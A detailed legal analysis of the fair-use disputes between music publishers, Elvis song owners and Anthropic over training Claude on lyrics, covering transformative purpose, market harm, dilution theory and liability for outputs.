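Anthropic opened its April 2026 brief on lyrics by comparing training to human learning. Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a person learns from "reading and re-reading books, poems, stories, lyrics" and then internalizes their themes and style. Anthropic argued that training similarly leaves Claude able to "reason, explain, code and create". The company also used the Supreme Court's test for a transformative use, saying that the result "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character", as quoted in MLex's *Claude transforms music lyrics it learned from, Anthropic says in US case* (2026).

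The comparison with a human reader covers only part of what Anthropic did. It is a good reason to let Claude use a rhyme scheme or mood it picked up from old love songs, since people may do the same. But Anthropic also made several files of "All Shook Up", which a person who learns the song by heart doesn't do. The company needs the older cases about search engines and game consoles to justify those files.

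The publishers also attack the comparison in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), arguing that copyright exists to encourage people to write and that Claude needs no encouragement. They add that the purposes Congress listed in section 107, such as criticism and teaching, all involve human creativity. This seems one of their weaker points, because search engines aren't human authors either, and courts have found their copying fair.

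The publishers mainly respond that Anthropic describes its purpose too broadly. *Warhol* requires a court to examine the specific use that the copyright owner challenges, and the publishers challenge the use of their lyrics, not AI training in general. They say Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply those lyrics on request, rework them, and write new ones that compete with them. For example, an advertiser who wants words for a jingle could ask Claude instead of paying a songwriter. The publishers also say Anthropic has no evidence that training on their lyrics helped Claude with computer code or radiology images.

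Both descriptions of the purpose are accurate, because Anthropic trained a general model and that model can write songs. In *Warhol* the Court could isolate one license for one magazine cover, but a training run is harder to divide. The same weights produce Claude's code and its verses, and an engineer would struggle to show what one lyric contributed to either. That difficulty could hurt Anthropic, which has the burden of proving fair use.

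The publishers also say that Anthropic's internal records show it trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics, despite what the company now says about teaching language patterns. Under *Warhol*, a copier's intentions matter less than what it did with the work. That limits both how much the records help the publishers and how much Anthropic can gain by saying it had no interest in lyrics.

### How the judge in the authors' case ruled on training

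Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use. His *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) found the purpose of training transformative, "spectacularly so", and rejected three arguments that the plaintiff authors made against this.

The authors first compared training a model on their books to training a person on them, and said they should be able to refuse such use. Judge Alsup replied that people may have to pay to get a book, but that charging them each time they remember it or draw on it when they write would be "unthinkable".

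They also argued that Anthropic wanted the creative parts of their work, which copyright does protect. He answered that someone could read the modern classics for their exceptional prose, memorize them, and write in a blend of their styles without breaking the law.

Finally, the plaintiffs in Judge Alsup's case argued that the law should not let computers do what people may do, and cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross had copied short summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing research tool, and a Delaware judge found that the use was not transformative. Judge Alsup considered that case different because Ross's tool did not generate new text and did the same job as Westlaw. The music publishers say *Ross* is the better guide for lyrics because Claude competes with the songs it learned from.

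Judge Alsup also assumed, in the authors' favor, that the models had memorized their books almost word for word. He still found training fair because the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. So Anthropic did not need to prove in his court that its models contain no copies. But he cited the absence of infringing outputs under the first, third and fourth fair use factors, and wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if users had seen such text.

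After Sony and Warner sued, Anthropic told Hong that training is "a transformative fair use—as the court held in Bartz". The court did hold that for the Bartz plaintiffs' books. The publishers say the ruling doesn't settle the question for their lyrics because, unlike those plaintiffs, they allege infringing outputs.

They make two further objections to the ruling, and to a similar one in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another 2025 case about training on books. They say both judges considered the use of text in general and neglected the particular works. They also say neither judge weighed the transformation against the commercial nature of the use, as *Warhol* requires. The second objection is correct about Judge Alsup's discussion of training, which doesn't weigh Anthropic's commercial purpose. Weighing it may not have changed the result, since Google is also a commercial company and won its case about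 scanning books.

### Did Anthropic need the lyrics?

Anthropic says that it needed the collection of text that contained the lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company said in April that it trained Claude on lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, and that it had gathered the lyrics with other text from the web. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further in September, arguing that it could not have built a general-purpose model without gathering essentially everything that anyone can read online. Anthropic also said that it did not specifically seek out lyrics, and that they made up a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered.

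Anthropic had made much the same argument about books in the authors' case, where it called the plaintiffs' books a minuscule part of its data and the scale of that data "effectively a technological requirement". It said a model learns general patterns only from a huge number of examples that vary in subject, style and length. Without that much data, it said, Claude "literally could not exist".

Anthropic cited many trillions of words in the authors' case but hundreds of billions in the publishers' case, perhaps because it was describing different models or collections. The earlier claim is also more modest in one respect, because a company that needs data of a certain order of magnitude can lose 1 percent of it and still have enough, while one that needs essentially everything has much less to spare.

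If a lyric has about 300 words, the 499 songs in the first publishers' case come to about 150,000 words. In a collection of 200 billion words, that is less than one word in a million. Even if each lyric appeared a thousand times on different websites, the songs would make up less than a tenth of 1 percent of the collection.

The publishers argue that this smallness weakens Anthropic's defense. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that they argued in August that a company with no particular need for their lyrics has no justification under *Warhol* for copying them. By that argument, Anthropic is like a musician who merely finds a sample useful, rather than 2 Live Crew, which was parodying the song it copied. The publishers had already suggested in their March motion that Anthropic could stop training on their lyrics, "which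 it insists is not necessary to its business anyway".

This is the publishers' strongest argument because it rests on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic has trouble explaining why it needed the lyrics if it says they were unimportant, but if it says they were important, it has to explain what for, and the obvious answer is writing songs.

According to PayAuthors' summary of the September reply, Anthropic says it needed the web's text as a whole and did not collect it to reproduce lyrics. The company points out that anyone can already find lyrics free online and that it uses guardrails to stop Claude from producing them.

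Free access to lyrics is weak evidence of purpose, because a company may want its chatbot to answer questions that websites already answer, as chatbots often do. Many lyrics sites also pay publishers for licenses, so the lyrics are free only to the reader.

### "We needed everything" and "we did not seek lyrics"

The two statements can both be true. A polling company may need a thousand people for a survey without needing any particular person. In the same way, Anthropic can need a vast amount of text without needing it to include "A Little Less Conversation".

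But they are consistent only if "everything" is an exaggeration. If training a model required every public text, it would require the lyrics too, and Anthropic could not call them incidental. It is more defensible to say that training requires an enormous and varied collection, and that almost any single work in it is dispensable. That does not explain why Anthropic could not have left lyrics out.

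The difficulty of removing lyrics from training data only partly justifies training on them. Lyrics turn up in forum posts, video captions and album reviews, and no filter would find all of them. But Anthropic already removes duplicates and filters its data, so it could presumably exclude well-known lyrics sites without losing much, and the publishers' argument doesn't depend on a perfect filter.

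Anthropic's position can also be defended on principle. Almost every owner of a text on the web could say that Claude would manage without it. If that were enough to defeat fair use, they could all refuse, and there would be no collection left to train on. But under Anthropic's position, the more works a company copies, the less any single one matters, and the easier it becomes to say that the company did not seek that one. Copying a million songs would then be easier to excuse than copying ten, which would be an odd result for copyright law.

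Judge Alsup considered the same problem in a case about books and thought the authors' argument was stronger on this point than on others. He wrote that fair use is strongest when a productive use requires borrowing from a specific work, and weakest when it does not. For the purposes of the motion, he accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models on other books or on no books at all.

He nevertheless sided with Anthropic, because copying need only be "reasonably necessary", not strictly necessary. Training a model on a mixture of books and other texts would still have required hundreds of thousands of books. Since using so many was reasonable, he concluded, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next". This is the best available answer to the publishers' point, but Judge Lee can reject it, and the publishers would say that he ignored the Supreme Court's instruction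 to examine the specific use.

Judge Alsup had another reason for finding fair use, but it fits lyrics less well. Read in the authors' favor, the evidence showed that Anthropic had come to value books like theirs for their good writing, and that its customers wanted Claude to write as compellingly. The authors had offered this as evidence against the company, but the judge counted the benefits of training on strong examples in favor of fair use. By calling lyrics a byproduct, Anthropic gives up a similar argument about them. It could say that lyrics taught Claude rhyme, meter and compression, which would fit its claim that training data must be varied, but the publishers would quote that as an admission that it copied songs to teach Claude songwriting.

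How much it matters under *Warhol* that Anthropic had no particular need for these lyrics depends on how Judge Lee resolves the dispute about purpose. If she agrees that training has a very different purpose from a song, Anthropic may not need to show why it used these lyrics. If she thinks that supplying lyrics was part of the purpose, Anthropic's statement that it had no particular need for them would hurt its defense. So the publishers probably can't win on this point alone.

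The byproduct argument could also fail on the facts. It fits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge mass of text. It fits fine-tuning much less well, because a developer then trains the model further for specific objectives. If the publishers' evidence shows that Anthropic's staff deliberately used lyrics in fine-tuning, the company could hardly call those copies accidental.

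### Copying whole songs

The second factor probably favors the publishers. They cite *Leadsinger*, a 2008 decision about a karaoke company in which the federal appeals court for the western states placed song lyrics within "the core of copyright protection". Judge Lee has to follow that court. In the authors' case, Anthropic argued that this factor favored it because the books were already published and it had used them for a transformative purpose, but Judge Alsup counted it against the company for all the copies. He also thought the factor mainly helped in assessing the others, and he still found training fair.

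The third factor is less settled. Anthropic copied entire lyrics, as it had copied entire books, and it argued in the authors' case that its transformative purpose required copying entire works. A model trained on only every other line of a text would learn less about how sentences and arguments fit together. Courts accepted complete copies in the search engine cases for a similar reason, since people can't search the parts of a book that Google hasn't scanned.

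Google, however, had to copy a particular book to make that book searchable. Leaving a Presley song out of Claude's training would not have noticeably affected the model's general abilities, so Anthropic can more easily explain why it copied texts in full than why it used any particular one.

Judge Alsup's reasons for resolving this factor in Anthropic's favor may be harder to apply to lyrics. He said, quoting the decision on Google's book scanning, that the amount copied matters less than the amount the copier makes available to the public as a possible substitute. That amount was zero for the authors' books. The publishers say it was substantially the whole lyric for their songs, and that Claude produced exact or near-exact copies of all 499 when their investigators asked for them.

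Because lyrics are short, it is harder for Anthropic to defend outputs that repeat them. If Claude repeated 300 words, that would be 0.3 percent of a 100,000-word novel, but it could be an entire song. The publishers also cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Harper & Row*, in which a magazine lost its fair use defense after taking about 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000. They use the case against Claude's outputs, to which it applies much better than to copies that stay inside the company.

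### Are training and outputs separate uses?

Anthropic wants Judge Lee to consider training separately from anything Claude produces. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic argued in September that the publishers wrongly merge the two into one use, contrary to *Warhol*. On this view, a lyric in Claude's output might infringe copyright without making the earlier training unfair.

*Warhol* gives Anthropic good support for judging training separately from outputs, since the Supreme Court judged the licensing of Warhol's picture to a magazine separately from its creation. Judge Alsup also considered each use separately, finding that training was fair use but keeping a library of pirated books was not. Under this approach, the publishers could still recover for infringing outputs.

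The publishers reply that Claude's outputs show the purpose of the training. If a company trains a model on song lyrics and the model recites them on request, a court may reasonably suspect that recitation was one of the aims. Anthropic answers that recitation is a bug, according to Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution, say music publishers*, and in the authors' case it said that memorizing training data makes a model worse at generalizing.

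Anthropic can't easily separate training from outputs completely, because it relies on outputs in its own defense. Its evidence that training has a new purpose is that Claude writes code, explains things and helps with research. If those outputs help show the purpose of training, a court can hardly ignore outputs that contain lyrics. Judge Alsup also considered outputs. He treated the finished models and the Claude service as evidence of how training used the books, and the lack of infringing text in the outputs helped Anthropic.

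Anthropic has also divided up its uses differently in the two cases, each time in the way that most helps its defense. It told Judge Alsup that it had copied the authors' books for a single use, training, which would have covered the library copies too. In the publishers' case, it asks the court to consider the uses separately. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the first concerns copies made before training and the second concerns text produced afterwards.

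A likely compromise would be to treat the outputs as separate acts of infringement and also as evidence about training, giving them more weight the more common they were. A few recitations obtained by the publishers' own investigators would be weak evidence of why Anthropic trained Claude. The publishers would have much better evidence of purpose if ordinary users often asked for lyrics and received them, or if Anthropic's engineers tested for it.

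### Which steps apply to the 274 Elvis songs?

Anthropic could repeat its argument about purpose almost word for word for the Elvis songs, because the model is general-purpose whether the lyric is "All Shook Up" or one of Universal's songs. The argument about scale also applies, and the fraction is even smaller. At 300 words each, the 274 lyrics total about 82,000 words, or one word in every 2.4 million of a 200-billion-word collection. Anthropic could also give the same reason for copying whole texts. The Elvis plaintiffs could use the publishers' reply about *Warhol* unchanged, and the second factor would probably favor them for the same reason.

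The byproduct argument fits only some of the alleged sources. It fits Common Crawl and the YouTube subtitles, where lyrics are scattered among billions of unrelated words. It is harder to apply to pages behind a login or a paywall and to books from a pirate library, because the argument relies on a need for everything publicly available, and these sources are not public web text.

The argument is also weaker for newer models. In 2021 or 2022 Anthropic might have collected lyrics without thinking about them. After October 2023 it knew that music publishers objected, so if it kept collecting lyrics for new versions of Claude, it did so knowingly. That knowledge would not settle fair use, since Judge Alsup read *Warhol* to mean that the objective use is decisive, and he did not base his ruling on bad faith. But it could affect whether any infringement was willful, and so the size of any award.

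Anthropic is in a better position on outputs in the Elvis case than in the publishers' case. The publishers say they have an output in which Claude copied the lyrics for each of their 499 songs. The Elvis complaint reportedly contains none for its 274 songs, which makes the case look more like the books case, in which Anthropic won on training. If the Elvis plaintiffs produced conversations in which Claude recites their songs, Anthropic would have to argue that those outputs should be considered separately from training, as it does against the publishers.

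## Does training on lyrics harm the market for songs?

The public evidence so far shows Claude causing little financial harm to songwriters and publishers. That may not be enough for Anthropic to win on the fourth fair use factor, because courts also consider what would happen if many companies did the same thing, and because Anthropic has to prove that its use is fair.

The two sides in the first publishers' case disagree about three possible harms. Claude may give people lyrics that they would otherwise get from a licensed service. Anthropic may be avoiding a licensing fee for training on songs. And songs with AI-written lyrics may compete with human-written ones for listeners and royalties. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that the October hearing touched on Claude's ability to produce competing work, and that Judge Lee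 made no ruling there.

### How courts measure the harm

The test for market harm comes from the Supreme Court's 2 Live Crew decision, which Concord Music Group and the other publishers cite in their March 2026 motion. Courts consider both the harm from the defendant's own copying and whether "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort" would substantially damage the potential market for the work or its adaptations. Someone who photocopies a songbook costs the publisher one sale at most, but if everyone did it, nobody could make a living from songbooks. Under this test, a copier can't defend itself by arguing that its own share of the damage is small.

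The publishers rely heavily on this rule. According to PayAuthors, they argued in August that they need only show that harm would be likely if the use became widespread. If that is right, they would not have to show that Claude has already cost them money.

How much training harms the market for songs depends on what one assumes every developer would do. Anthropic would describe its conduct as training on lyrics and successfully stopping its chatbot from reciting them. If every developer did that, lyrics sites would have little to fear from recitation. The publishers would describe a chatbot that gives out full lyrics on request, and many of those sites might close if every chatbot did so.

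In the lawsuit that authors brought against it, Anthropic (2025) argued that its copying harmed no "cognizable market", meaning no market whose loss counts under copyright law. A publisher can lose money in ways that don't count. For instance, a harsh review that quotes a songbook may ruin its sales, but the reviewer owes the publisher nothing for the quotation.

### Does Claude replace licensed lyrics sites?

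The publishers already sell the right to display lyrics. Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs say they license lyrics to two aggregators, LyricFind and Musixmatch, which supply search engines such as Google and sites such as Lyrics.com. They also license lyrics to Genius, Spotify, Apple Music, Facebook, YouTube and others. People use these services to look up a song's words, identify a song from a half-remembered line, or find a translation. The publishers say Claude has answered all three kinds of request with their lyrics, without a license, and that this threatens their income from the licensed services.

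They claim a similar loss in the market for adaptations. They license lyrics for sheet music, karaoke products, greeting cards, remixes and merchandise, and say Claude combines their lyrics with other text in many of the same ways.

Anthropic's main factual answer is an expert analysis finding that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics. PayAuthors' summary of the September reply includes this finding but not the expert's method or any numbers. If the expert found only that people search for lyrics as often as before, that would not show that Claude had no effect, since searches might otherwise have grown. A better study would compare songs or countries where people used Claude heavily with similar ones where they didn't.

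Even a well-designed study might miss a real effect, because Claude is one of several popular chatbots and many of its users come for programming or office work. Its effect on lyric searches could be too small to detect even if chatbots together had a large one. The publishers could accept the expert's finding and still argue that the study measured the wrong thing, since the test concerns the effect of widespread conduct, not just Claude's.

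Anthropic calls its current guardrails "extremely effective". If they are, people can't easily get lyrics from Claude, and it would be surprising if Claude had reduced interest in lyrics sites. The finding would then support how Anthropic runs Claude now, but it would provide less evidence about earlier versions that, according to the publishers, recited their songs.

Still, Anthropic has offered evidence on a point it has to prove. The publishers argue in their motion that widespread copying of this kind would have "catastrophic effects" on lyric licensing. Evidence that a licensee paid less, or declined to renew, because of chatbots would help them match Anthropic's expert.

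This first harm comes mostly from outputs. If Claude never produced a protected lyric, Anthropic could train on "All Shook Up" without taking any visitors from lyrics sites. Judge Lee could therefore do as Anthropic would like and count lost visitors against the outputs rather than the training. But the publishers quote Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same court, because he was discussing training when he wrote that it would be easier to find market harm if a model could regurgitate the books it had copied.

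### The refused injunction

The publishers had already tried to prove market harm when they asked Judge Lee for a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained Anthropic while the case continued. In January 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide, she approved an agreement that required Anthropic to keep its guardrails. The agreement dealt with outputs for the time being but left training in dispute.

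The judge refused the injunction on March 25, 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers had offered no evidence of lost deals or worse terms in their existing licensing markets, and their claims about the emerging market for AI training were speculative. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's false sense of isolationism in AI and copyright* explains that the judge also found the publishers had not shown how using lyrics as training input could lower their value, and that the harms they described came from outputs.

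The decision helps Anthropic less than it might seem. To get a preliminary injunction, the publishers had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't make good later. Judge Lee found that money damages could address any harm here. Money can repair an unpaid license fee, so she could consistently refuse the injunction and later count the lost fee under the fourth factor.

The judge did not decide whether training was fair use or whether copyright owners have a right to a market in training licenses. The publishers had the burden of justifying the injunction, whereas Anthropic has the burden of justifying its copying. Evidence about licensing that was speculative in early 2025 may also be less speculative now.

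### Can publishers count the license fee that Anthropic didn't pay?

The publishers' second theory is that Anthropic should have bought a license to train on their lyrics, and that not doing so harms a developing market. Anthropic answers in its April brief that the publishers cannot claim such a market, according to PayAuthors.

The basic objection to counting a missing license fee as market harm is what lawyers call circularity. Anyone who relies on fair use hasn't paid for a license, so if the missing fee counted, the fourth factor would always favor the owner. The argument also assumes its own conclusion, because an owner loses a fee only if the law required the user to pay one. A critic who quotes six lines of a song in a review doesn't harm the song's market by not buying a license, even if the songwriter would have sold one.

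Courts avoid circular reasoning by counting lost fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In 1994 the appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Journal publishers had already set up a clearinghouse that sold permission to photocopy, so Texaco could have paid without much trouble, and the court counted the lost fees. The music publishers cite that decision for the general point that lost royalties can matter.

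Their supporters say AI training has now reached the same stage. In its *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the RIAA argues that a workable market for licensing music to AI developers already exists, and that this removes "the danger of circularity". According to Publishers Weekly (2026), groups including the Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild make a related argument about books and journalism, saying that unlicensed training interferes with the deals copyright owners are signing with technology companies.

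In their motion, the publishers mention hundreds of agreements between copyright owners and AI developers, and say they have licensed works for training to several companies, including Udio, whose software generates music, and Klay Vision. Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026) reports that Universal also made deals in 2025 with Stability AI and with Splice, a music-making platform, and announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia in January 2026. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said Klay's model was "trained entirely on licensed music".

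These agreements show that some AI companies will pay for music. They are weaker evidence about Claude, because most of the named partners make or plan to make music products. A company that makes a music generator needs recordings and compositions that the maker of a text chatbot may not need, and it may also be paying for rights in the finished songs. A closer comparison would be a license that let a general-purpose language model train on lyrics alone, with a price per song. None of the deals that the publishers name in their motion, or that Grainge described to investors, is clearly of that kind.

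Anthropic has itself looked into licensing text. Judge Alsup found in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* that in February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers that spring about licensing books for training, then let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought the talks might have led to agreements had they continued, since another large technology company soon reached one with a major publisher. That makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that training text can't be licensed, at least from a big publisher with a large catalog, though licensing every forum post that quotes a chorus would be much more difficult.

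Still, Judge Alsup didn't count the lost license fees against Anthropic. He accepted that a market for training licenses might develop, but held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to it. Judge Chhabria also rejected the lost-fee theory as circular, since a fee is lost only if the use required a license in the first place. Both judges had found the use transformative, and a copyright owner can't create a right to be paid for a fair use by offering to license it.

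The U.S. Copyright Office sides with the publishers on this in its 2025 report on AI training. It says that licensing weighs against fair use where it is available or likely to be feasible. If licensing some kinds of work were impractical, there would be no functioning market to harm, and the market-harm factor might favor the developer.

The RIAA's reply answers only half of the circularity objection. It shows that owners aren't inventing a market for the lawsuit, but not that a market for licenses makes unlicensed use unfair. Parody would still be fair use even if songwriters sold licenses for it and a few cautious comedians bought them. Whether training is more like parody or Texaco's photocopying depends on whether its purpose differs from that of the songs. If Judge Lee agrees with Anthropic about purpose, the lost fees will probably matter little. If she doesn't, the deals with Udio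 and Klay should help the publishers.

### Do AI-written songs dilute the market?

Under the third theory, market dilution, AI-made works can harm a market by flooding it, even if none of them copies a particular song. For example, somebody could ask Claude for a new ballad about a hesitant lover, set it to music and put it on Spotify, where it would compete with "Can't Help Falling in Love" without repeating a line of it.

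Judge Chhabria gave the theory its best-known judicial support on June 25, 2025, two days after Judge Alsup's ruling in the authors' case. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (N.D. Cal. 2025), thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria wrote that copyright law is concerned above all with preserving people's incentive to create. He said training without permission would be illegal "in most cases" because generative AI lets people produce endless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He expected plaintiffs to often win the fourth factor, and with it the case, by showing dilution.

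Meta won anyway because the authors had barely argued dilution and had no evidence of it, while Meta had offered expert evidence that its models had not hurt their sales. The authors had concentrated on two other harms, that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees. The judge rejected both because Llama could produce no more than about fifty words from any of the books and the argument about lost fees was circular. He said that he ruled against these authors because they had made the wrong arguments, and that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

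Judge Alsup rejected dilution as a matter of law. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works, and said copyright law does not prevent that kind of competition. Judge Chhabria thought this a poor comparison, because teaching schoolchildren to write does not give millions of people the means to write a book in minutes.

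The Copyright Office took the same view as Judge Chhabria shortly before he published his. It admitted that the theory was "uncharted territory", but pointed out that the fourth factor refers to any effect on the potential market. The music publishers quote its warning that AI could dilute markets for works of the same kind as those in the training data, leaving authors with more competition for sales, more difficulty reaching audiences, and a smaller share of royalty pools.

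Anthropic argues that this misunderstands the fourth factor. It told Judge Lee that fair use is "anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition", according to Complete Music Update. Under that view, an owner can object if a copy replaces the song, but not because a transformative use helped a new competitor enter the market. This limit makes sense because if publishers could count losses to songs that copy nothing of theirs, they would gain some control over styles nobody owns, such as the love ballad or the twelve-bar blues.

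On the other hand, section 107 doesn't limit the market effect to substitution by copies, and the scale of the competition is new. A songwriter who learned from old records writes perhaps a few hundred songs in a lifetime, while Claude's users could produce that many in a morning. Judge Lee can adopt either of the two judges' views.

### How much are people listening to AI songs?

Even if Judge Lee accepts the theory, the publishers still need facts to support it. Concord Music Group and the others say that a service such as Spotify divides a fixed royalty pool according to each song's share of streams, so every stream of an AI song lowers the payments to everyone else. They also say the volume of AI songs will crowd out new songwriters. In August they added that AI-generated songs were crowding streaming services and charts.

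Anthropic disputes the claim of market harm by quoting Universal, one of the plaintiffs. On March 5, 2026, eighteen days before the publishers filed their motion, Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, told investors that the company saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. Music Business Worldwide reports the figures behind the statement. People were uploading 60,000 AI tracks a day, or about 22 million a year, but Nash put genuine listening to AI music at less than half of 1 percent of the total. The ten leading AI acts of 2025 ranked between 7,049th and 92,141st in the world.

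Much of the remaining activity was fraud, in which people artificially stream AI tracks to collect royalties. Deezer, a French streaming service, identified 85 percent of its AI streams as fraudulent and excluded them from royalties. Nash also anticipated the publishers' argument about the future, saying that AI saturation was already "a marketplace reality" and that the company could see how little it had affected revenue.

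If a catalog earned $1 million a year from a fixed streaming pool and AI songs took 0.5 percent of that pool, the catalog would lose $5,000 a year. If Claude had written the words for a tenth of those songs, its share of the loss would be $500.

Universal's statement doesn't prove that dilution is harmless, however. It concerned Universal's total revenue, and Concord and ABKCO didn't make it. A loss could also be large without being "material" to a company of Universal's size. Universal took in €3.605 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and half of 1 percent of that would be €18 million, though only part of the revenue comes from streaming.

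Universal also has contracts with streaming services that exclude purely AI-generated content when calculating its artists' royalties. These terms may explain some of the result, and a smaller publisher may not have them. Universal can tell investors that it has protected itself from AI-generated content and tell a judge that such content is harmful without contradicting itself. But its statement to investors still hurts the publishers, who want a ruling without a trial, because it makes it hard to argue that no reasonable person could doubt the harm.

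The figures are even less informative about Claude. They count AI tracks, mostly without showing who wrote the lyrics, and Claude doesn't generate audio. Some of the tracks may be instrumentals, and others may use lyrics from another chatbot or from the person who uploaded them. The figures also leave out songs that people perform themselves with lyrics by Claude, which a streaming service would find very hard to detect. The publishers need evidence of where the lyrics came from, such as records of how often Claude's users ask for songs and what they do with them.

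It is also hard to establish how much of the dilution was caused by training on protected songs. Judge Chhabria wanted to know how the threat to the authors' market would differ if developers could not copy their books. For lyrics, that means comparing Claude with a version never trained on protected songs. That version could still learn from poems, prose and songs whose copyright has expired. If its lyrics were almost as good, training on the publishers' songs would have caused little of the dilution. Removing one publisher's songs would probably make no measurable difference, but removing all protected lyrics might. The rule about widespread conduct gives the publishers some basis for making the comparison with all protected lyrics removed.

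### What would the owners of the Elvis songs have to prove?

Formally, Anthropic would have to prove fair use against the Elvis plaintiffs too. But copyright owners who bring no evidence of market harm can still lose, as they did against Meta. The Elvis owners' songs also differ from most of the publishers' catalogs in ways that affect each theory of market harm.

To prove that lyrics sites lost visits because of Claude, the plaintiffs would need Claude outputs that contain Presley lyrics. They allege that Claude has generated recognizable lyrics, but Popular AI notes that their complaint does not publicly provide outputs for each of the 274 compositions. They would then need their licensing contracts and royalty statements to show what they earn from displayed lyrics and whether it has fallen. The catalog's fame helps, because many people look up the words of songs like "Can't Help Falling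 in Love", so there is income to measure. It would also help to compare traffic to the pages for these 274 songs with traffic to pages for similar songs that chatbots refuse to recite.

The owners' claim for lost training fees would be more convincing if they had already licensed the songs to an AI company or could show a serious offer for them. They could cite Universal's deals to show that music licensing exists, but Universal sells access to millions of songs. An AI company might not bother to negotiate for 274, so the owners would need to show that at least one would, perhaps through an agency that bundles many small catalogs.

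Dilution is the hardest theory for the plaintiffs. Judge Chhabria expected AI to hurt little-known writers much more than famous ones. For example, he thought AI-written mysteries probably wouldn't affect Agatha Christie's sales much but might keep the next Christie from finding readers. Someone who wants to hear "Don't Be Cruel" is unlikely to accept a new song in its place. The plaintiffs' obscure songs are easier to replace, but they presumably earn much less, so their owners would lose less money.

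The owners could make a better version of the argument based on the royalty pool. Even if every Presley fan keeps listening, each stream pays slightly less when AI songs take a share of a fixed pool. The owners would have to show that their contracts, unlike Universal's, don't already exclude AI tracks from the calculation, and connect a meaningful part of the AI listening to Claude. They might also argue that an advertising or film producer who wants something that sounds like 1956 could use an AI song instead of licensing a lesser-known Presley song, though a producer who wants the audience to recognize the song would still have to pay for a license.

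Anthropic could add that dilution is a concern because it discourages people from writing, and that many of these songwriters are dead. The owners could reasonably reply that Congress chose a long copyright term, and that a songwriter today can sell a catalog for more because the buyer expects to earn from it for decades. "Don't Be Cruel", for example, came out in 1956, and its US copyright can last until the end of 2051. The owners would still have to show that AI had reduced the value of catalogs, for example with a buyer who offered less for old songs because of it.

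## Who is responsible when Claude produces protected lyrics?

Anthropic says that when Claude gives someone protected lyrics, the person who typed the request is the infringer. The music publishers say Anthropic is, because it chose the training text, built the model and sells access to it. Judge Lee does not appear to have ruled on the question by early December 2026.

Her answer could matter a great deal to the Elvis plaintiffs, whose only infringement claim against Anthropic is for direct infringement. If users make the copies, nothing in the complaint would let the plaintiffs collect damages for infringing outputs.

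### Four kinds of output

The disputed outputs range from word-for-word lyrics to new songs. The differences matter legally, but at a hearing on October 30, 2026, Judge Lee complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Verbatim lyrics are the simplest case. IPWatchdog's *Latest Copyright Suit against Generative AI Targets Anthropic's 'Claude'* describes examples from the publishers' first complaint, in which Claude gave nearly identical lyrics when asked for Katy Perry's "Roar" or Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive". It is hard to deny that somebody copied these songs, so the argument is mostly about who did.

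Claude can also include protected lines in a song the user wanted to be new. The publishers said that a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie", though the request named neither the song nor its writer. A request for a song about moving from Philadelphia to Bel Air produced the theme of "The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air". A court would have to decide whether such an output copies enough protected wording to infringe, since a few stock phrases would not. It would also have to decide who is responsible for a copy the user did not ask for and might not recognize.

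If a user asks Claude to rewrite a named song, such as "All Shook Up" with modern slang, the main question is whether the result is an unauthorized adaptation. A rewrite can infringe even if most of the words are different. The user chose the song and asked for the change, which helps Anthropic's argument about responsibility. Some rewrites, such as parodies, may be fair use.

Finally, a user might ask for a rockabilly song about jealousy and get one that shares no lines with any existing song. Copyright does not protect a genre or a theme, so this song would not infringe, and nobody would be liable for it. The publishers still cite such songs as evidence of why Anthropic trained on lyrics and how that training harms their market.

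### Who makes the copy?

Under the volition requirement, a company directly infringes only if it causes the copying itself. In their March 2026 motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers rely on *VHT v. Zillow*, a case about photographs on a property website. The appeals court for the western states said in that case that a company can meet the requirement by controlling or instigating the copying, or by selecting the material. The publishers say Anthropic selected lyrics for its training data and built a system that delivered them to users. They also cite a ruling that automated steps can be volitional when a company designed its software to perform them for its own financial benefit.

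According to PayAuthors, Anthropic answered in April that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer. The company had already said in its October 2023 comments to the Copyright Office that responsibility for an output generally rests with the user who entered the prompt.

The photocopier comparison helps Anthropic most when a user pastes in lyrics and asks Claude to repeat them, because the user supplies the text, just as a copy shop customer brings the book. Someone who asks Claude for "Roar" may supply only the title. Claude is then more like a shop that keeps songbooks behind the counter and copies a page for anyone who asks.

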